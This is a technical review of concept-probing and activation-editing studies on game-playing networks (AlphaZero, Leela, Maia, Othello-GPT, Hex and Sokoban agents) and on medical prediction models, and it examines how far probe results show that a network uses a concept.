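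A single network might represent human concepts only because of its random starting weights, so McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second AlphaZero network and published its plots for every concept. They used three training runs for the value analysis and found similar piece values in each.

AlphaZero's training runs did not always favor the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the alternative 86 and 89 percent. We therefore can't predict which move a network will favor just from knowing that it has learned familiar concepts.

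Outside researchers can't repeat the original study because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) instead probed networks from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's training method and published the resulting networks. These networks had the same 20-block design as AlphaZero but learned from different self-play games. Hammersborg and Strümke tested eight yes-or-no concepts, including mate threats and attacks on a queen, at 12 points in training, and found very similar patterns for all eight.

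The basic result is therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to DeepMind's network. However, Hammersborg and Strümke did not test Stockfish's graded scores, so their work doesn't confirm that threats and imbalance become harder to read from later blocks. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports similar probing results for an AlphaZero-style network that plays Hex, another board game. Researchers can also change activations in open networks to test their causal effects, and have since done so for several games.

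All these studies look for concepts that people already have. In later work on AlphaZero, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that might be new to people and taught them to four grandmasters.

### Testing concepts without familiar openings

All the positions in McGrath and colleagues' study came from ordinary chess, where every game starts from the same arrangement. Certain squares, pawn formations and piece placements therefore often occur together, and a probe can learn these regularities instead of the concept. Chess960 disrupts these regularities by shuffling the back-row pieces before the game. The pieces move the same way and most strategic ideas still apply, but memorized openings no longer help.

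Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used Chess960 to test a 270-million-parameter transformer. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster strength without search, but plays Chess960 closer to amateur level. The researchers took positions for six strategic concepts from an existing test suite. Experts then labeled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. One concept is the knight outpost, an advanced square where a pawn protects the knight and enemy pawns can't easily drive it away.

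The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two kinds of linear probe, fitted on ordinary chess and tested on each version of the game. Guessing would score about 50.

| Concept | Sparse probe, ordinary chess | Sparse probe, Chess960 | Logistic probe, ordinary chess | Logistic probe, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
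| Center control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

Accuracy fell for every concept, by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. These drops are smaller than the 10 to 20 percent reported in the paper's text. Every probe in the table still did much better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of abstract understanding.

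The results suggest only that the probes relied partly on features of ordinary chess. That could be a weakness of the probes even if the network represents the concepts well. Each probe had 1,024 weights, and the test suite contains only 1,500 positions. Different people also labeled the ordinary chess and Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues report no results for an untrained network or the raw board, so the concepts may be harder to read from Chess960 positions, whatever the network does with them.

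Fitting new probes on Chess960 could help settle this. If they were accurate, that would mean the network still represents the concepts and only the old probes failed. The new linear probes scored between 59 and 76 percent, often below the old ones, but each had fewer than 200 positions to learn from, and low scores are expected with so little data.

Accuracy also fell with depth. The sparse probes were about 80 to 85 percent accurate in layers 2 to 5, but by layer 15 most probes were at 50 to 65 percent. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift toward "alien" representations. In AlphaZero, by contrast, most concepts leveled off after block 10 and only some faded. But McGrath and colleagues gave their linear probes the activations for the whole board, while the linear probes in the Chess960 study used only the activations at one place in the sequence, the one from which the network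 evaluates its chosen move. Information about the rest of the board may remain elsewhere in the sequence. A third probe that used the whole sequence was less accurate overall, but it was also more complicated and had equally little data.

The Chess960 study raises the question of whether the AlphaZero probes rely on regularities found throughout ordinary chess. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes on far more positions, which makes memorizing individual positions less of a concern, but more data from ordinary chess would not remove those regularities. The Chess960 study can't show that AlphaZero memorized openings or that its concepts would fail in Chess960, because AlphaZero has a different design and learned from its own games. Researchers could run the test fairly easily on Leela's open networks, because a program can compute concepts such as "White can capture the queen" for as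 many Chess960 positions as they need, without expert labels.

### What changes when a network plays at a higher level?

AlphaZero became stronger because training changed its weights, so the effect of skill is hard to separate from everything else that changed. The Maia networks, which learn to predict human moves, allow a cleaner comparison. They take a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can make the same network play like a beginner or an expert without changing any weights.

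Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how this setting affects Maia-3. The network has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is a small unit that passes information between squares. Litman removed one head's output at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

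average depth = sum of (layer × effect) / sum of effects

If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 3 and a head in layer 6 has an effect of 1, the average depth is (2×3 + 6×1)/4 = 3. If the layer 6 head's effect grows to 3, the average becomes (2×3 + 6×3)/6 = 4, although the layer 2 head's effect has not changed.

Litman applied this to forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The depth rose at each of the 18 steps between ratings. The change resembled the example above. One head in an early layer kept a roughly constant effect, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential for knight forks.

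The effects behind quiet moves and blunders also moved deeper, even though blunders became less likely as the rating rose, so greater confidence in strong moves can't explain the whole shift. A separate measure, the depth at which a fork reaches 75 percent of its final score, also increased.

This makes it harder to say where a network handles a chess idea, since the location can change with the input while the weights stay the same. But Litman measured which heads affect a move's score, while McGrath and colleagues measured where a concept becomes readable. The results don't show that AlphaZero's concepts moved deeper as it improved. AlphaZero has no rating input, so this particular shift can't occur in it.

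In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used concept probes on the earlier Maia-2. They chose more than a million positions in which the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. On these, it chose the best move 14 percent of the time in the lowest rating band and 89 percent in the highest. They fitted probes for 172 concepts at 11 skill levels. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 percent, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point between levels. Probes fitted at one level also worked well at the others.

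Part of this stability may come from Maia-2's design, which encodes the board before the rating has any effect. Simple facts about the position may already be easy to read at that stage. Still, the network's moves changed greatly while the concepts remained equally readable. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, most of the strong moves returned at low ratings.

In AlphaZero, concepts became readable at about the time that play improved, but this timing doesn't show that the concepts caused the improvement. In Maia-2, play improved without concepts becoming more readable, so probe accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a network will play. The Maia-2 result doesn't show what happened during AlphaZero's training, where the weights themselves changed.

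## Do game-playing networks act on the concepts found in them?

McGrath and colleagues found chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations but did not change the activations to test whether its moves depended on those concepts. Researchers studying other games have tested this more directly. Some gave networks positions that a player can win only by applying a concept, and others edited a network's activations and recorded how its moves changed.

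### Hex: play improves before the probes do

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board, using nine patterns that Hex players learn by name. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces of the same color share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other to connect the pieces.

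The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept and fitted linear probes at every layer of 21 saved versions of the network. For comparison, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and fitted probes on those boards too. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but the patterns on them mean nothing in Hex. A better score on real boards therefore suggests that the network computes something about neighboring cells.

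To test whether the agent uses the concepts, the researchers built 100 positions per concept in which the player loses unless it answers the opponent's moves correctly. By the end of training, the agent could win such positions for all seven patterns that help a player connect or block. Its success rate began to rise about halfway through training, before probe accuracy did, and both leveled off near the end.

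The agent also began to pass the tests with search before its network could pass them alone. As in chess, the network learns from the search, so search probably finds the winning replies first and the network then learns the patterns that require them. The evidence for this order is modest, because the researchers counted a score as improved once it was 5 percent above its starting level, and success rates and probe accuracies may not reach that mark at comparable stages of learning. They also did not edit the activations, so the study can't show that the agent plays a bridge because it represents one.

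The other two concepts concern cells that a player should leave alone, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Probes detected these concepts less well, and the trained agent still made useless moves in 25 percent of the tests. It may recognize that these moves are useless and make them anyway, because its reward depends on winning, not on winning quickly. In one position where Black was certain to win, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Since a useless move in a won game doesn't reduce the agent's reward, these tests don't show whether it fails to recognize dead cells.

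### Othello: a board that the model never saw

In Othello, players place a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, then flip the trapped discs to their color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model learned to predict the next square without seeing a board or any rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. They also trained a copy on data that left out every game that started on one of the four possible opening squares. Its predictions on test games were still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time, so memorized games can't explain the result.

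A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, read the contents of each square with an error of 1.7 percent at the best layer, against about 26 percent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different color, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, versus 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well (0.06 errors versus 2.59) for boards that no legal game can reach, which the model can't have learned from examples.

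### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

Li and colleagues found that linear probes for black, white and empty squares did poorly, and concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made a linear probe work on the same model by relabeling the pieces as "mine" and "yours".

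A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

color = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations contain m and t separately, a linear probe can add them but can't multiply them. A black disc belongs to the player to move about half the time, so m alone says almost nothing about color. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication.

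The accuracy of the failed probe fits this explanation. About 53 percent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 76.5 percent of the time (53 + 47/2). Nanda and colleagues measured 75 percent for the linear probe with the old labels, so it probably detected which squares were occupied and little else.

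The failed probe was therefore evidence against only one definition of the concept. Black and white had seemed the natural labels to people, and Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting such preconceptions onto a model. In this case, the nonlinear probe's success was a useful clue that the information was present in some form.

The new directions also made editing simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer to change a disc's owner left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors per position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

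However, the model's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions there, with an average of 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99. The model may use both the board representation and a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

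### One set of rules or many?

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the model more likely uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, than a short general procedure, even though its board representation is readable. One rule they found shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. If B4 or C4 is actually "mine", the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct the error.

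They also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In layers 4 to 6, single neurons responded almost perfectly to groups of these patterns, and together these neurons covered 75 percent of the patterns. But switching off one such neuron lowered the probability of the matching move by only about 1.5 percent on average, so no single neuron has much influence.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They described each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70 percent of the variation in the neuron's activity. They then switched off all the neurons that matched a particular pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the center, the move's probability fell below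 a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8 percent of positions where a different pattern did. The rules matter, but other mechanisms must also contribute, because the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in most cases.

Local rules are compatible with a board representation, since the model could use them to compute the board and then to find the legal moves. They may even be unavoidable. A reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that a network that runs its checks in parallel would look like many unrelated local rules even if it followed a simple algorithm. Another reader noted that the model has only 8 layers, while the obvious way to reconstruct a board takes up to 60 steps, one per move.

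The quality of the rules a model has learned matters more in unfamiliar games. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and nonlinear probes recovered the board state from it with up to 91 percent accuracy. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Vafa and colleagues in which a championship-trained model treated the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. The model trained on random games did not have this problem.

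Even that model gives some probability to illegal moves, though its top choice can be legal almost every time. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. Linear probes could also distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke, but Cao and colleagues leave for future work whether the probes' directions affect the model's choices.

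### Leela: future moves and a preference for safety

Chess engines such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero search through possible continuations outside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network also looks ahead by itself. The network they studied is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

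The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has one best line of play, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered Leela's answer but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed position into the original and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

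Copying the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The landing square of the first move and the square with the changed piece also had large effects, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

An attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, just one of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third's with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

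These results are good evidence that the network uses future moves in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along more than one line of play, but both varied greatly with the position.

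A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's output step to the activations after each layer to find the move it would choose if the computation stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. As before, cutting the same attention connection lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases. The network chose a different first move even though probes could detect the future move and that move influenced the network's output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the puzzles, and the network preferred a quiet alternative in 68 percent.

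Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network discarded correct solutions because it had learned to prefer safe play. They changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong at the end. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than stop the network from discarding solutions. The measure of threats comes from Stockfish, and it is still unknown how the network itself produces the preference.

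The training objective does not seem to cause the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the failed puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move, so training on these positions would have favored the solution. They suggest that a preference for safety helps in most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong.

### Sokoban: redirecting a plan

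In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that has no search procedure and no built-in model of what its actions do. The agent's network has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

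The researchers probed for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They obtained the labels by letting the agent finish each level. Their probes used only the 32 activations at the square itself, but did far better than probes fitted to the raw board. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes became more accurate during the wait, which suggests that the agent was still improving its plan.

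To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Normally the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of travel to the start of the long one. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

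| Layer changed | Agent's route, fitted probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, fitted probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions sent the agent the long way about 30 percent of the time, and their success rate varied widely. Disturbing the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The box results at layer 3 are the most convincing, because random directions almost never worked there. The researchers also marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest.

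At points in training when the probes were more accurate, the agent also gained more from waiting before it moved. This is consistent with the other evidence, but it is only a correlation.

### Why a represented concept may not decide the move

Probes and behavior agree closely in Sokoban partly because Bush and colleagues labeled each square with what the agent went on to do, so an accurate probe had to predict the agent's behavior. The labels for Hex and Othello describe the board, and those for Leela describe the best line of play. These labels don't depend on what the network does, so a probe can be right about a position in which the network plays badly.

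The task also matters. The Othello model only has to predict legal moves, which depend only on the board and whose turn it is. If the model uses its board representation, editing that representation should change the predictions in a known way. A chess network has to choose among legal moves, and many considerations affect that choice.

Suppose a network scores a sacrifice by adding 2 points for the attack it leads to and subtracting 3 for its risk, while a quiet move scores 0. If the network converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, the sacrifice gets

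e^(2−3) / (e^(2−3) + e^0) ≈ 0.27

and the network prefers the quiet move. Removing the 2 points for the attack would lower the probability of the sacrifice to 0.05, so the look-ahead clearly affects the output even though it doesn't decide the move. Halving the penalty for risk would raise the probability to 0.62, and the network would play the sacrifice. Leela's actual computation is more complicated, but this is how an intervention can confirm that a network uses a concept while the network still chooses against it.

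In Hex, a concept such as a dead cell may have no effect on play because the agent can ignore it without losing. Late in an Othello game, the model may find the legal moves before it has computed the complete board.

Search can also override the network's choice of move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela engine with enough search, it recovered the solutions that the network alone had rejected. The engine needed less search to do this when it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead of the final one, although the final layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved.

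## What have concept probes found in medical prediction models?

Probe results are harder to check in medicine than in Othello, where a program can label every position correctly and the rules determine how the legal moves should change when a researcher edits the board. People have to decide whether a medical image shows a finding, and they often disagree. Nobody knows which findings a network used to reach its diagnosis, either. Most medical studies therefore judge a probe's results by comparing them with what doctors already believe.

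### A concept score that matched a model's errors

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) by the abnormalities in a photograph of the retina. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that predicts this grade. TCAV measures how often a small step toward a concept raises the network's score for a class. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for findings that doctors associate with that grade and low for an unrelated finding.

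The results for grade 1 matched expectations less closely. Microaneurysms, the typical sign of this grade, had a high score, but so did a second concept, labeled HMA or aneurysms in the paper, which is more common at grade 2. The network also often graded these mild cases as grade 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

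The score drew attention to a plausible cause of a real error, but it is weaker evidence for that cause than it seems. A high score for grade 1 means that more HMA would raise the grade 1 score, which by itself would make the network less likely to answer "2". HMA would explain the error only if it raised the grade 2 score even more, and a TCAV score can't show this because it ignores the size of the derivatives. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether reducing the influence of HMA removed the errors.

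Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, applied TCAV to another retinopathy network, using public data. Their concept labels came from outlines of six kinds of abnormality in four datasets. For each concept, they chose 45 images with the abnormality and 20 sets of 45 without it, and balanced the other abnormalities between the images with and without it. Most scores matched the grading guidelines.

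The exception was small abnormal vessels known as IRMA, which had the highest score for grade 2, although doctors associate them mainly with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard then searched the data and found IRMA in several grade 2 pictures. They add that the network had graded several grade 3 eyes as grade 2. Both accounts are reasonable, but people who look for a reason after a surprising result can often find one. The two researchers describe the overall agreement with medical knowledge as encouraging for clinical use, and suggest that ophthalmologists test the explanations next.

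The rarest findings had few examples. Only one dataset labeled IRMA and new vessel growth, and it had 49 images of new vessel growth, so the 45 examples used were nearly all that were available. The significance test used the same 45 in every run, so it could not detect any peculiarity they shared.

### Concept pictures from other hospitals

Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the appearance of the cell nuclei. Graziani and colleagues tested whether nuclear size, shape and texture affect a network that classifies small patches of lymph node tissue as tumor or non-tumor with 92 percent accuracy. They took these measures from a separate dataset in which annotators had outlined more than 21,000 nuclei from several organs. A program computed each measure from the outlines in 300 patches of breast tissue, so nobody had to decide whether a nucleus counted as "large". They then used regression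 concept vectors, which point in the direction that a measure increases.

Two texture measures had the clearest effects. A step toward higher contrast raised the tumor score for 75 percent of the test patches, while a step toward higher "correlation", meaning that neighboring pixels have more predictable brightness, raised it for only 10 percent. Graziani and colleagues point out that the standard grading system also treats unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign. They also repeated the analysis 30 times and compared each measure directly with the network's output, and contrast had the strongest relationship, with a correlation coefficient of 0.41.

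That relationship is also a reason for caution. In the concept patches, contrast tended to be higher where the network predicted tumor, and the collection had no tumor labels that could have been used to separate contrast from tumor. The regression may therefore have partly captured the appearance of tumor. A step along its direction would then raise the tumor score even if the network did not use contrast.

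The concept patches also came from different laboratories than the patches used to train the network. In *An interpretable semi-supervised framework for patch-based classification of breast cancer*, El Shawi, Kilanava and Sakr (2022) took nuclear concepts from what appears to be the same collection, which covers 18 hospitals and seven organs. Only five of its images show breast tissue, and they cut these into 100 patches. Their network was trained on slides from 162 women at two American institutions. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so if most of the large nuclei came from one of the five images, a probe for nuclear size could learn that image's color instead.

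Similar problems can arise when researchers pool several datasets. In one of the four retinal datasets that Storås and Sundgaard used, all 81 pictures show microaneurysms, so a probe could gain a little accuracy by recognizing that dataset's camera. The effect is probably small here, because the pool contains about 2,150 pictures with microaneurysms, but it would be larger if most examples of a finding came from one hospital.

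*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tests pathology models on tissue from many hospitals and guards against this by never putting tissue from the same hospital in both the fitting data and the test data. A probe may still learn to recognize a hospital's slides, but this no longer improves its test accuracy.

### Six concepts and two independent checks

In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021), Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues built three networks that predict whether a breast tumor has the estrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) or HER2. These proteins help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally need a special stain to detect each one, but the networks used only ordinarily stained tissue. The AUROCs for ER, PR and HER2 were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.81 on small patches, and 0.86, 0.75 and 0.60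 on whole slides.

Breast pathologists helped choose six concepts: high-grade tumor, low-grade tumor, lobular carcinoma, carcinoma still confined to the milk ducts, changes in the connective tissue around a tumor, and immune cells within the tumor. The researchers drew at least 100 patches per concept from regions that pathologists had marked on 45 slides. Low-grade tumor was associated with ER-positive predictions, and immune cells with ER-negative ones. Low-grade and lobular tumor counted toward a PR-positive prediction, and high-grade tumor toward a PR-negative one. Pathologists already knew of most of these associations.

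The CAVs for high-grade and low-grade tumor may both partly represent tumor in general, because Gamble and colleagues selected the comparison pictures from all tissue areas, including areas without tumor. The opposite results for PR suggest that the CAVs also captured something about grade.

Two other analyses did not use the CAVs. In the first, a program sorted tumor patches into 25 groups by appearance, and five pathologists described ten patches from each group without knowing the predictions. Several of the groups with low predictions for all three proteins contained higher-grade tumor with immune cells, which fits the TCAV results. But immune cells also appeared in some groups with high ER predictions. In the second, pathologists reviewed saliency maps, which mark influential pixels. For positive ER and PR predictions, the maps highlighted low-grade tumor and the rows of cells typical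 of lobular carcinoma.

The grouping also exposed a probable error. The networks mostly rated patches from mucinous tumors, which contain pools of mucus, as negative for ER and PR, although earlier studies had found that most such tumors are positive. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few of these tumors. TCAV could not have revealed this error because mucus was not among the six concepts, and any list of concepts that doctors expect to matter may have such gaps.

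### When doctors disagree about the labels

Skin lesions are harder to label than nuclei because the criteria depend on judgment. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that distinguishes melanoma from ordinary moles and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The concepts were criteria dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks or a bluish-white veil over the lesion. The labels came with two public image collections.

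In the larger collection, with 823 usable pictures, every probe did better than probes fitted to random labels. The smaller one had 200 pictures, only 30 of which showed streaks, and many of its probes barely beat the random ones. Lucieri and colleagues left out concepts whose probes were less than 55 percent accurate. In both collections, the TCAV scores for the remaining concepts looked as a dermatologist would expect, with irregular features counting toward melanoma and regular ones toward moles. The researchers also sorted new pictures along each CAV and found the concept clearly visible in the highest-ranked ones.

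They acknowledge that doctors often disagree about where these features are and whether a lesion has them. Random disagreement mainly makes a probe less accurate, but systematic disagreement is worse. For example, an annotator who already suspects melanoma may be quicker to call the streaks irregular, and the label then contains part of the diagnosis it is supposed to explain.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

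Even perfect labels would leave a problem, because findings occur together with diagnoses. Suppose a collection contains 100 melanomas and 100 moles:

| Diagnosis | With irregular streaks | Without irregular streaks |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 60 | 40 |
| Mole | 20 | 80 |

Suppose also that a network recognizes melanoma by color alone, and the probed layer records only whether the lesion is a melanoma. A probe for irregular streaks then does best by predicting "streaks" for every melanoma and "no streaks" for every mole. It is right for 60 + 80 = 140 of the 200 pictures, or 70 percent, while a probe with random labels would get about 50 percent.

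The probe's CAV points from "mole" to "melanoma". Moving along it always raises the melanoma score and lowers the mole score, so the TCAV score is 1 for melanoma and 0 for moles. A dermatologist would take this as confirmation that the network treats irregular streaks as a sign of melanoma, but the network can't detect streaks. Testing with random labels doesn't reveal the mistake, and neither does repeating the analysis with new samples from the same collection. Fitting the probe on melanomas alone is a better test, because this probe could do no better than chance there.

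In the melanoma experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, the TCAV scores also looked medically plausible, even though the CAVs behind them were unreliable. Agreement with clinical knowledge is weak evidence that a network uses a concept, because a network that uses something correlated with the concept can produce the same agreement.

### Concepts that develop over time

A hospital record changes from hour to hour, and a concept such as an infection may be visible only in how several measurements develop. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) extended TCAV to this kind of data. Its network processes the records of intensive care patients one hour at a time and predicts, with an AUROC of 0.80, whether a patient will have sudden kidney damage within the next 48 hours.

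The researchers defined concepts with rules based on clinicians' advice. Each rule selects patients and a period, such as the 24 hours before kidney injury in patients who had received a certain drug. For comparison, they chose patients without the concept who were similar in age, sex, length of stay and whether they died in the hospital. They fitted probes to every hour in the period, to the last hour only, or to the change from the first hour to the last. Probes fitted to every hour worked best at other times.

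To follow a concept in one patient, they measured whether the activations had moved toward it during the previous 24 hours:

presence at hour t = (z_t − z_(t−24)) · v / |z_t − z_(t−24)|

Here z_t stands for the activations at hour t and v for the CAV. The result is positive if the activations have moved toward the concept and negative if they have moved away. This measure does not involve the prediction, so Mincu and colleagues also computed the usual derivative along the CAV.

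They first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the truth. Each of two hidden concepts controlled its own five measurements and its own outcome. The method correctly found that each outcome depended only on its own concept. But the two concepts shared no measurements, so the test was much easier than using the method on real records, in which illnesses and treatments overlap.

The results for real patients were harder to interpret. One concept was the use of NSAIDs, painkillers that can harm the kidneys. The researchers compared patients who received NSAIDs before a kidney injury with patients who had a kidney injury but never received them. The presence of the concept rose as the injury approached, but it reached similar values in both groups. The CAV may therefore partly track failing kidneys. It had only a small effect on the predictions, and Mincu and colleagues could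 not tell whether the CAV was poor or the network hardly used the information.

A second concept, antibiotics, was meant to stand for bacterial infection. Its probes were 61 to 65 percent accurate, significantly better than chance, and the concept influenced the predictions. But a prescription depends on the doctor's judgment as well as on whether the patient was infected. For a third concept, the patient's sex, no probe was significantly better than chance. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the network ignores sex, since the period or patients they chose may have been unsuitable.

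They also warn of confirmation bias. An analyst can change the period, the comparison patients or the type of probe until the expected concept appears. A clinician reviewed the concepts and results, but a reviewer who sees only the final version can't tell how many other versions the analyst tried.

### Medical foundation models

Researchers have recently probed larger models that handle many tasks. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Harrison.ai that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports. The developers fitted probes for 17 findings in chest X-rays and 24 in X-rays of bones and joints. On held-out data, the average AUROC was 0.87 for the chest and 0.90 for bones and joints. They fitted the two groups separately, so a probe could not succeed just by telling chest X-rays from the others. But the bone and joint group covers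 several parts of the body, so a probe for scoliosis, for example, could still gain accuracy by recognizing a spine.

The averages hide large differences:

| Finding | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scoliosis (chest X-rays) | 0.999 |
| Breathing tube | 0.965 |
| Pacemaker | 0.956 |
| Spiral fracture | 0.961 |
| Any fracture | 0.800 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.797 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.776 |

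Probes easily decoded devices and findings with a distinctive shape, but had more difficulty with some common and important findings. A high score can have more than one cause. For example, a probe for breathing tubes could rely on other equipment that tends to appear in the same X-rays, because patients with these tubes are usually in intensive care. Mall and colleagues stress that a model does not necessarily use a finding that a probe can decode, and they treat steering as a separate line of evidence.

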